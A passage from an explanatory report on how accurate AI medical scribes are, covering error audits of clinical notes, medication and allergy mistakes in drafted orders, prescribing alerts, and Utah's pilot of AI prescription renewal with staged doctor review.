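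A product in use may have quite a different rate per sentence. The 1.47% is an average across 18 experimental set-ups, including at least one that the researchers rejected because it made so many errors. TORTUS's undated post *Hardening The Shell* reports that only about a third of the company's notes from real consultations were free of hallucinations before automatic correction. An automated detector did the counting, and the company doesn't explain how this figure relates to its earlier one. If each note had 30 sentences and errors were independent, it would imply a rate of about 3.5% per sentence. The company's two published rates, 1.47% and about 66%, could both be correct because the first counts sentences and the second counts notes.

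### How the census reached one note in three

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations: 57 British primary care consultations recorded with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient encounters and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched each of the study's 565 notes twelve times and proposed 13,678 candidate errors, most of which the researchers filtered out.

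The same model, Claude Opus 5, then rated the importance of each candidate, and the researchers dropped the 7,780 it rated low without auditing them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, each reviewed the remaining 5,898. Each read the full note and transcript and was told to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. The two agreed on 86% of the candidates. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the other 812 and kept 195.

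After review, 618 candidates remained, about one in ten. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share falls to 27.3% without the invented names and sexes, and to 24.8% without the invented dates as well. Neither lower figure is the rate for a scribe connected to patient records, because such a scribe could make other errors when the records and the conversation disagree.

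The headline error rate also depends on the choice of consultations. The models found errors in 43.4% of notes on the British recordings and 28.3% of notes on the US ones. The figure was below 20% for the consultations the researchers wrote, even though they had planted traps in most of them.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. Fox, a physician who built the system, upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and a clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 of 12. This suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. However, the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever someone has flagged. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so we can't tell from their judgements which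 explanation is right.

Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, and they state that they build evaluation tools commercially. Such a company benefits if hospitals accept the paper's two main conclusions, that scribes make many errors and that error rates need careful measurement. However, the census did not use or test any of the company's own products, and the team has published its prompts, verdicts and code so that others can repeat the method. They have not named the three scribes or released the notes, so outsiders cannot recheck the counts for each product.

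### What a different instruction did

Because the reviewers had such strict instructions, Fox and colleagues measured how much the strictness mattered. They gave Claude Opus 5 the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, about a fifth of the total, to review again with the same evidence and settings. This time, they instructed it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

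| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates kept | Share of candidates | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus tiebreaker, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidate errors kept from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had kept, plus 889 more. As a result, the share of notes judged to contain an error was 28% under the strict instruction and 97% under the lenient one. The choice of model also mattered. The researchers would have reported errors in more than half of the notes if they had used GPT-5.5 alone with the strict instruction.

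The strict figure counts errors that are hard to dispute, and the lenient one shows how much a careful editor might want to change, but none of these figures is the true rate. The experiment tested only how reviewers judged candidate errors, since they all saw the same list. A different search might have found errors missing from that list.

Two scribe vendors have found the same effect in their own products, in preprints that Fox and colleagues cite. In Vachhani and colleagues (2026), the rate of flagged content fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences were counted as supported. In Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes, and a vendor could honestly publish either figure.

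### Why the share of omissions varies

The census also found proportionally fewer omissions than other audits. They made up 23.1% of its findings, compared with 54% to 83% for Biro and colleagues and 76.3% for Anderson and colleagues. The highest share, 86%, comes from a study of notes that ChatGPT wrote from transcripts. Those notes had 23.6 errors per case, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Bracken, Reilly and colleagues, 2025).

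The strict instruction explains much of the difference. A reviewer looking for reasons to reject a suspected omission can usually argue that the missing detail wasn't important enough to include. An invented symptom is harder to defend because the reviewer can check for it in the transcript. In the census, 24.6% of suspected fabrications survived review, compared with 6.1% of suspected omissions. Fox and colleagues calculate that omissions would have been the largest class if they had survived at the same rate as fabrications.

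The reviewers could also reject a claimed omission because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A model re-read a sample of 40 rejected omissions and classified 10 as rejected for this reason. Whether that is fair depends on how people read notes. If the draft mentions a penicillin allergy only in the last line of the plan, a doctor who checks the allergy heading won't find it. Some published schemes count a fact as missing unless it is in the right section.

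Rubrics probably have the opposite effect. A list of facts that a note should contain helps reviewers find missing ones, but it is unlikely to have a line for a symptom that appears in the note though nobody mentioned it. Even so, omissions are probably the most common kind of error. They ranked first in every audit described here in which clinicians counted them, including Taylor and colleagues' audit, which used no rubric, and Asgari and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence count.

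Fox and colleagues point out that their census agrees with Taylor's pilot if both count notes instead of errors. In the census, 15.4% of notes had an omission, against 18% in the pilot. This is weak support for either figure, because methods this different could easily produce similar numbers by chance. The pilot relied on doctors' memories of their own patients in 2024, and the census relied on AI models reading transcripts of mock consultations two years later.

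### Notes that clinicians write

All these rates describe drafts that no clinician has yet corrected, and the notes that scribes replace had errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that a human-written note has on average at least one error and four omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of mock consultations. Researchers often use these notes as model answers when they test AI-written ones. Every clinician-written note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Missing facts were the most common kind.

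The standard was whether facts in the transcript had reached the note, and a good doctor leaves some of them out on purpose, so the result doesn't mean that all 98 notes were bad. Comparing the 10.7 with the census's 1.1 findings per AI-written note also doesn't show that scribes are ten times as accurate, because the two figures come from different procedures. The lenient instruction alone raised the census figure to 8.9 per note.

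A fair comparison needs the same consultations and the same judges. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for Suki, made such a comparison for the company's AI scribe in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. The scribe wrote a note on each of 97 recorded visits from October 2024, and a physician who had not been at the visit wrote another from the recording and transcript. Two specialists then judged each pair without knowing who or what had written each note.

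Judges found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The second figure is surprising, since the physicians had the recordings to work from. Some physicians may have made careless mistakes, or the judges may have counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations. If the judges did that for both kinds of note, 31% is too high as an absolute rate, but the gap of 11 percentage points still suggests that the scribe did worse. However, the comparison included few physicians, because one physician wrote all the human notes in each of the five specialties. Despite the extra hallucinations, the judges preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%.

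A study by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, found a much larger gap in favour of human note-takers. Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, who included physicians, pharmacists and nurses (UW Medicine, University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. In a case of acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner, a trade publication for clinicians in US government service.

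Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another, according to NEJM Clinician, both patient and clinician wore masks. The gaps were wider with noise and masks. The human note-takers were also working outside a clinic, without patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than the ones they normally write. The researchers' contracts prevented them from publishing results for individual vendors, so it is unclear whether a few poor products lowered the average.

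By contrast, AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes in a small outpatient trial. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, one written by the clinician in the usual way and one by an AI scribe. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. Eighteen pairs is thin evidence, but the clinicians' notes came from routine work, and those are the notes a scribe replaces.

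### What the quality scale measures

All three comparisons with human notes used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). A reader gives the note one to five points for each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. Totals therefore run from 9 to 45. Researchers often add or drop items, which is why the scores above are out of 50 and 40.

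Only one of the nine items measures accuracy, so high scores on the others can offset a note's errors. In the outpatient trial, the AI notes scored higher overall but slightly lower on accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, a quarter of the key facts were missing or wrong, yet the notes averaged 36, close to the 36.6 that Bracken and colleagues give as typical of a good note. Bracken and colleagues also describe a study in which ChatGPT's notes scored 35.9, compared with 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed notes, even though four of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained invented material.

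Raters may not agree on the scores either. Walker and colleagues (2017), whom Fox and colleagues cite, had two people rate each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, so one rater's score said almost nothing about the other's. Palm and colleagues, by contrast, report high agreement in three of their five specialties. They used a different statistic:

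rWG = 1 − (observed variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings)

rWG measures how close two raters' scores are, and it can be high even if the raters disagree about which notes are better. If one rater gives a note four points and the other gives it five, and they swap on the next note, each pair of scores is one point apart. That gives an rWG of 0.75, above the 0.7 that Palm and colleagues count as high, yet the raters have ranked the two notes in opposite order. A high rWG therefore doesn't show that raters can use the scale to tell better notes from worse ones.

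Clinicians also disagree about individual errors. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Written criteria can improve agreement. In the companion paper to the census, two AI models grading the severity of errors had an agreement of 0.18 without a rubric. Two models using a rubric reached 0.66, although the models and some test items differed.

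### Which figures can stand side by side

Most of the audits allow a conversion to errors per note or to the share of notes with an error:

| Audit | Notes | Errors per note | Notes with at least one | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 44, scripted visits | 2.9 | 70% | Hospital group and university |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, simulated visits | 16.4 | Not reported | University and hospital group |
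| Taylor and colleagues | 356, real visits | 0.4 | 32% | University health system |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, mock consultations | 4.2 | Not reported | TORTUS, a scribe vendor |
| Palm and colleagues | 97, real visits | Not reported | 31% (hallucinations only) | Suki, vendor of the scribe tested |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, mock consultations | 1.1 findings, about 0.5 distinct errors | 31% | Composo, evaluation tools |

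Audits have reported from 0.4 to 16.4 errors per note, so using the same unit isn't enough to make two audits comparable. Three audits found errors in about 31% or 32% of notes, but Palm and colleagues counted only hallucinations, and the other two used very different standards. Their similar results therefore don't establish an error rate of one in three notes.

Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Anderson and colleagues ran the same recordings through all five products and graded the notes with the same rubric, so the free product did perform worse on those visits. The differences between AI and human notes in the Suki and Veterans Health Administration studies are sound in the same way, though they depend on who wrote the human notes. The differences between products in the Fox census are not reliable, because Scribe A received the transcript as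 text while the other two received audio, and Scribes B and C switched ranks when the reviewer became lenient.

Vendor studies need more caution but can still be informative. Suki's researchers blinded the judges to which notes came from its product, and published a result that was unfavourable to it. In a post comparing its scribe with three competitors on 50 consultations, TORTUS reported that 86% of its own notes were free of hallucinations, against 74% for the best competitor. The TORTUS notes had already gone through the company's automatic correction. The company probably scored them with the same detector that guided the corrections, which would have given its product an advantage. The post doesn't describe any check by outside clinicians.

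Some audits also tested models that vendors have since replaced. Taylor and colleagues collected their notes in the summer of 2024, Palm and colleagues used visits from that October, and Anderson and colleagues finished testing in February 2025. Of the audits here, only the Fox census, which used notes from June and August 2026, is known to have tested recent products. Nobody has tested both old and new versions with the same method, so the published rates can't show how much scribes have improved.

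## Medication and allergy errors, in notes and in drafted orders

Allergies and medication account for 111 of the 618 findings in the Fox census, more than any other group. These 111 findings come from 33 consultations and all three products, and amount to about 47 distinct errors. The AI models that graded severity rated 96 of them as critical. Fox and colleagues named the group after omissions, but it also contains wrong doses, wrong drugs and an allergy with no basis in the recording.

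The group's rank is less certain than its contents. Fox and colleagues sorted the findings with a clustering program and tried 24 combinations of settings, and this group split into smaller ones in all but one of them.

### Wrong doses, wrong drugs and an invented allergy

In one consultation, the clinician tells the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and adds "that's the full dose". Scribe B's note has "500mg up to four times daily". The daily maximum is therefore half what it should be:

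Spoken: 2 × 500 mg × 4 = 4,000 mg a day

In the note: 1 × 500 mg × 4 = 2,000 mg a day

Both numbers in the note come from the conversation, but the note omits the word "two". If the patient comes back still in pain, a colleague who reads the note might raise the dose to what the patient is already taking, when the patient needs a different treatment.

Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A later reader would wrongly think the patient has a heart or blood pressure problem and would not know about the ibuprofen, which could matter if someone prescribes a blood thinner, because ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. Scribe C also changed Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Similar sounds may explain the second error, though Fox and colleagues don't trace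 the cause of either. Both wrong words are names of real drugs, so a spellchecker would not catch them, and cetirizine would look plausible in the notes of a patient with a skin complaint.

In a consultation about chest pain, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient's answer was inaudible, but Scribe B's note records a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack because it helps to stop the clot from growing, and anyone who trusted the note might withhold it. In another consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but Scribe B's note includes a prescription and doesn't mention allergies.

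The dose errors are among the best-supported findings in the census. Reviewers upheld 37 of 115 suspected errors in doses and measured values (32%), the highest share of any category, because numbers can be checked directly against the transcript. Wrong drug names are probably undercounted, since Fox and colleagues ran no search aimed at drug terminology. They also gave the products no patient records. A scribe with access to a medication list that included ibuprofen might not have written nifedipine, but it might also have copied an old drug from the list into the note. The census can't show which would happen more often.

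### What a camera adds

Patients often answer questions about their medicines by holding up the box, which an audio recording cannot capture. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that used video as well as audio. Ten pharmacists acted out 110 interviews about a patient's medicines in pairs. The one playing the clinician wore glasses with a camera, and the one playing the patient had labelled boxes and bottles to show.

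Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each video recording into a form with the patient's name, date of birth and allergies, and five fields for each medicine. The researchers used ten recordings to refine their instructions to the model and the other 100, which covered 372 medicines, to test it. They compared the model's entries with a record that one pharmacist had made of each video and a second had reviewed. They then gave the model the same recordings with only the sound.

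| Field | Correct with video | Correct with sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details, including allergies | 96% | 91% |
| Drug name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Directions for taking it | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes | 98% | 99% |
| All 2,160 entries | 98% | 81% |

With video, the model made 46 errors (36 wrong entries and 10 omissions), or about one for every two patients. With sound alone, it made 410 errors (52 wrong entries and 358 omissions), or about four per patient.

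Video mostly reduced omissions. It reduced wrong entries much less, from 52 to 36, and that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.063). An omission in this study meant that the model left a field empty or marked it as unknown, which a clinician can see at a glance. A fact missing from an ordinary note leaves no such sign. With video, the model therefore made fewer errors, but most of those that remained were wrong entries, which are harder to spot. The model recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies, and a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. It also replaced dutasteride, one of two drugs in a combined prostate medicine, with solifenacin, a bladder drug, and recorded a medicine to be taken when required as one or two tablets at night.

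The comparison puts audio scribes at a disadvantage. Menz and colleagues refined their instructions using the videos, and a pharmacist who can show a label has little reason to read it aloud. The 28% for strength and form mainly reflects how much of this information was never spoken in the interviews. A clinician who knows that the scribe receives only audio could read the label aloud. The video results probably overstate performance in ordinary practice, because the rooms were quiet, the labels were newly printed and every patient had packages to show. Testing ended in May 2025, so newer models may do better with either kind of recording.

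### Extracting orders from a conversation

The same mistakes can cause harm sooner in a drafted order, because it goes to the pharmacy at sign-off. MEDIQA-OE 2025, organised by Corbeil and colleagues, was the first competition on extracting medical orders from conversations between doctors and patients. In its worked example, the correct entry for the new heart failure drug lists the description as "lasix 40 milligrams a day", the type as medication, the reason as shortness of breath from worsening heart failure, and the supporting dialogue as lines 126 and 127. Adding an order for omeprazole, which is also in the example, would count as inventing an order.

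The competition put the drug, dose and frequency in one line of free text, so it didn't test whether software can fill in the separate fields of a real prescription, or whether the software correctly fills in fields for details that nobody said aloud.

Scoring began by pairing each order from the program with the reference order whose description shared the most words. The match score depends only on how many orders found a partner:

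F1 = 2M / (2M + E + O)

Here M is the number of matched orders, E the number of extra orders the program produced, and O the number it omitted. For each matched order, the organisers scored the description and reason by their word overlap with the reference, and checked the type and line numbers. The final score is the average of these four scores.

| Model | Match | Description | Reason | Type | Lines | Average |
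|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.8 | 66.8 | 29.5 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 64.1 | 41.3 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.7 | 54.5 | 30.5 | 66.2 | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.5 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

If the winning program missed as many orders as it invented, its match score of 81.8 means that it missed about 18 of every 100 real orders and invented about 18 others. When it found an order, it nearly always got the type right. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. They worked from clean written transcripts, whereas transcripts in a clinic may also contain speech recognition errors.

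Some of the shortfall comes from the reference answers. The annotators who wrote them had an agreement score of 0.768, where 1 is perfect. One of the competing teams (Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues, 2025, *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025*) also complained that inconsistent annotations made it unclear what counts as an order.

A bigger problem for safety is that word overlap is a poor measure of danger. The overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both descriptions. Suppose the reference is "lasix 40 milligrams a day". A program that wrote "lasix 400 milligrams a day", a tenfold overdose, would match four of the five words and score 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80. A program that wrote "furosemide 40 mg daily", the same prescription under the drug's generic name, would match only the number and score 2 × 1 / (4 + 5) = 0.22.

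Karim and Uzuner, who entered Llama 4 Scout in the competition, checked its output on practice conversations with known answers. In one, the doctor wanted a white blood cell count in two to three weeks. The model wrote only "blood work", omitting the specific test and the timing. It also misread "two to three weeks" as the timing of a follow-up appointment. In another conversation, which had only medication orders, it added an email follow-up that wasn't ordered. On the competition's test set, 11 of its descriptions, out of more than 400 orders, contained text that was not in the transcript.

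*Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, describes a different error. When a doctor listed several laboratory tests together, models sometimes merged them into one order. The paper also reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, had a match score of 68.2 but scored 1.1 out of 100 for the supporting lines. A clinician who checked its orders against the lines it cited would almost always have read the wrong ones. The best score for lines in the competition was 63.0, which still leaves many orders with wrong or incomplete references.

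Asking a model to check its own work did not reliably help. Balachandran and colleagues compared a simple prompt containing one example with a longer procedure in which the model reasoned about possible orders, drafted them and checked them against a set of rules. With the same model, the longer procedure scored about a third lower, partly because the extra reasoning introduced connections that were not in the dialogue. The team thought the longer procedure might still be useful on noisier transcripts, but they did not test this.

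### One spoken order, field by field

Suppose Ruth, the patient with the bladder infection, comes back some weeks later with an itchy rash. She is still on amlodipine for her blood pressure and has been taking cetirizine for the itch. The doctor says, "Let's stop the cetirizine and try hydroxyzine, 25 milligrams at bedtime when the itching's bad." Hydroxyzine is an older antihistamine that makes people drowsy. An error can enter at any field of the order:

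| Field | Correct value | Possible error | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Hydroxyzine | Hydralazine, a blood pressure drug | The software mishears the name or matches it to the wrong entry in the order catalogue |
| Dose | 25 mg | 50 mg | A stored default replaces the spoken dose |
| Route | By mouth | By injection | The software picks the wrong form of the drug |
| Frequency | At bedtime, if needed | Three times a day | A stored default replaces the spoken instruction |
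| Quantity | Not spoken | 90 tablets | The software fills the gap from an earlier order |
| Reason | Itching | High blood pressure | The software infers it from the drug and Ruth's record |
| Status | Start hydroxyzine, stop cetirizine | Both drugs active | The software drafts the new order but not the stop |

One error can make another look right. If the software mistakes hydroxyzine for hydralazine and then looks in Ruth's record for a reason, it will find high blood pressure. The drafted order would give the wrong drug and the wrong reason, but the two would match each other and her history, so a doctor skimming for anything odd may miss both errors.

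Status errors come from misreading what the doctor has decided. A program could renew amlodipine just because somebody mentioned it, or miss a decision to stop cetirizine because it only looks for drugs to start. It could also queue orders for two antibiotics when the doctor had only offered a choice between them.

Products also differ in how an order reaches the clinician. In Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, a spoken order first appears as a line of text. If the hospital has turned on the connection to its record system, that system matches the text to one or more entries in its catalogue and lists them for the clinician to choose from. Microsoft calls the suggestions "memory aids" and tells clinicians to state clearly that they are placing an order, so an order phrased tentatively may not appear. Epic's product page *AI for Clinicians* describes a queue of orders for the clinician to verify,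 edit and sign.

Choosing a drug from a list gives the doctor a moment to notice a wrong one, but the doctor can also click the wrong line, especially in an alphabetical list where hydralazine and hydroxyzine are close together. A ready-to-sign order prevents that slip but makes it easy to accept the software's mistake.

### What a default dose adds

Now suppose the doctor says only, "Let's try hydroxyzine for the itching." The software has no dose or frequency to transcribe. Oracle's agent fills such gaps from sources like the physician's "favorites", and the trade site HIT Consultant describes this as inferring the likely dose and frequency. If Ruth's doctor mostly prescribes hydroxyzine for severe hives, the favorite might be 25 mg three times a day. The doctor had one tablet at bedtime in mind:

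Intended: 25 mg × 1 = 25 mg a day

Default: 25 mg × 3 = 75 mg a day

Both are ordinary prescriptions, but Ruth could end up drowsy at work on three times the dose her doctor meant, and nothing in the order would contradict the conversation.

Favorites are older than ambient scribes. Commure, a US vendor of order-entry software, offers them for orders that doctors enter by hand. They prevent some mistakes, such as ordering a strength that doesn't exist. Doctors who pick a favorite themselves are thinking about the prescription at that moment, but when software drafts the order, it picks the favorite and the doctor has to notice if it doesn't fit.

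A doctor who normally prescribes 25 mg of a drug might give less to a patient who is frail or has poor kidney function. Software that relies on past prescribing will tend to propose the usual dose unless it also accounts for such exceptions. The doctor may be slow to notice the problem because they have signed the same dose many times for other patients.

Errors could also recur because Oracle's agent draws on the patient's order history. If a doctor signs an order with a wrong default, that order may lead the agent to the same default next time. Oracle doesn't explain in its announcement how the software weighs a spoken instruction against a stored preference, or whether the screen distinguishes inferred values from spoken ones. A more cautious design would leave an unspoken dose blank or ask the clinician for it.

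### What prescribing alerts can catch

Order-entry software usually checks prescriptions automatically, whoever drafted them. Commure's dose alerts give information such as the maximum single or daily dose and whether to consider kidney function, and they account for age and weight where appropriate. The software also warns about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate orders. These checks compare an order with a drug database and the patient's record, but not with the conversation, so they can catch an order that differs from what the doctor said only if it also looks unsafe for that patient.

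| Error | Likely result of standard alerts |
|---|---|
| Ten times the intended dose | Dose alert, if the result exceeds the maximum |
| Half the intended dose of paracetamol | No alert |
| Hydralazine 25 mg for hydroxyzine 25 mg | No alert |
| Penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | Allergy alert |
| Penicillin for a patient whose allergy is missing from the record | No alert |
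| Aspirin for a patient with an invented aspirin allergy | Allergy alert, wrongly |
| A second order for a drug the patient already has | Duplicate alert |
| An order that the software failed to draft | No alert, because there is nothing to check |

A maximum-dose check would miss the halved paracetamol regimen, which is well below the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day. The correct regimen is right at that limit, so if either triggered an alert, it would be the correct one.

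A plausible wrong drug passes for a similar reason. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine both come as 25 mg tablets, and one tablet a day is below the maximum dose for either. Ruth has no allergy to hydralazine. Doctors sometimes combine it with amlodipine, so a system that warns only of severe interactions would probably give no warning. Even a check that compared drugs with diagnoses might pass it, because Ruth has high blood pressure.

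Allergy and interaction alerts depend on accurate allergy and medication lists. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the scribe leaves it out, the allergy check has nothing to compare the prescription with. The check can also miss an allergy that the scribe records correctly, if it appears only in the text of the note and nobody adds it to the allergy list that the software checks. An error in the medication list can hide an interaction. If the nifedipine from the census replaced ibuprofen in that list, a later prescription for a blood thinner would trigger no warning about the ibuprofen.

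An invented aspirin allergy, by contrast, causes a correctly working alert to warn against giving aspirin to someone who may be having a heart attack. The doctor could override the alert, but would first need a reason to doubt the record, and the patient may be too ill to correct it.

Even a justified alert doesn't necessarily stop an order. Some of Commure's dose alerts require the clinician to enter a reason for overriding them, but the clinician can close others without changing anything. For intravenous drugs mixed with additives, the dose check covers only the main drug.

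### What happens to drafted orders in practice

There appear to be no public figures on how many drafted orders clinicians accept, edit or reject. Oracle's and Abridge's announcements and product pages include none, although the companies or their customers could presumably collect this data.

Reports from hospitals give only indirect evidence about the accuracy of drafted orders. Dr Arican told Becker's Hospital Review that ambient orders at Stanford were among the advanced features "not yet delivering consistent value". That could mean that the drafts were inaccurate, or that checking them took as long as entering the orders by hand.

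At Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, the number of orders rose alongside the use of ambient AI. Anna Schoenbaum, who runs its digital applications, suggested to HealthTech (2026) that greater thoroughness might be the reason. Perhaps doctors with less typing to do think of more tests. Her account doesn't make clear whether the software drafted any of the orders. If it did, it may also have caught ones that doctors would have forgotten or proposed ones that they would not otherwise have placed. The increase in orders is not enough to determine which of these explanations apply.

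An acceptance rate would be of limited use, because doctors could sign 95% of drafted orders unchanged either because the drafts are excellent or because they aren't reading them. It would be more useful to know which fields doctors edit, how often they edit inferred values compared with spoken ones, and how many signed orders they cancel and replace soon afterwards. Pharmacists' queries would add another check, because pharmacists see the prescription without having heard the conversation or watched the software fill it in.

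## Prescription renewal by AI: the Utah pilots

A drafted order normally needs a doctor's signature. Utah has agreed to phase out that requirement for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a US company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Patients in Utah have been able to use the renewal system since January 2026. Seven months later, doctors were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

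Renewal is a narrower task than the drafting described so far. A clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, so the software only has to decide whether they are still right for the patient.

### From request to pharmacy

Suppose Ruth lives in Utah and is running out of amlodipine, her blood pressure drug. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), she would go to Doctronic's renewal website, confirm that she is in Utah, enter the drug, and choose a pharmacy in the state. She would then upload her ID and a selfie and pay $4.

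The remaining steps come from the contract that Doctronic and the state signed in October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Ruth photographs the label or the pill bottle, and the software reads the drug, the dose and her name. If the name doesn't match her ID, the software ends the request and gives her an email address for technical support. If it matches, the software checks Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it escalates the case to a human clinician.

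The chatbot then asks about eight topics:

- the drug's exact name, dose, frequency and route
- the condition it treats
- how well it is working
- side effects
- other medicines and supplements
- recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug calls for
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The system compares Ruth's answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription (for 30, 60 or 90 days) or escalates the case. It should escalate if her case falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if her condition suggests a complication from the drug. Ruth can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

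The system cannot start a drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, which US law restricts because people may misuse them. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list includes amlodipine, as well as hydroxyzine and hydralazine, the two drugs whose names can be confused.

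The photograph and the Surescripts record can confirm what a doctor prescribed, but not whether the doctor meant to prescribe it. If Ruth's doctor had signed the hydroxyzine order with the wrong default of three times a day, the label and the database would both show that frequency. The system would find no conflict and would probably renew the prescription with the error unless Ruth mentioned that she was drowsy.

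### What the state waived

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax such rules for a single company for a limited time if the agency that enforces them agrees. In the agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice when the AI renews a listed drug by the agreed procedure. The promise also covers a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber on such renewals.

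The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule requiring providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must log every decision the system makes, but the log belongs to the company. A patient who wanted to know why the system renewed a drug could not rely on the usual right to see the record.

The waiver applies only to enforcement by the state. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must obtain any federal permission it needs, though it is unsettled whether it needs any. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software, while states oversee the practice of medicine. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.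 An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The agency has also indicated that it will largely leave such products alone under the current administration, so in practice Utah is the main regulator overseeing Doctronic's product.

### Three stages of review

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three stages:

| Stage | Patients covered in the agreement | What doctors review |
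|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

After stage one, no doctor has to approve a renewal in advance, but in stage two a doctor still reviews each one afterward. The Utah Department of Commerce confirmed this in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026). A doctor who finds a mistake in stage two may have to call a patient who has already taken the drug. Some accounts leave this stage out. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, for example, goes straight from 250 reviewed cases to decisions "without direct human oversight".

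Stage one was in force in April and still was in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has published no announcement since then of a move to stage two, which needs the AI office's approval. The agreement's first twelve months ended in October 2026, and the office's FAQ describes any continuation as a new decision rather than an automatic renewal.

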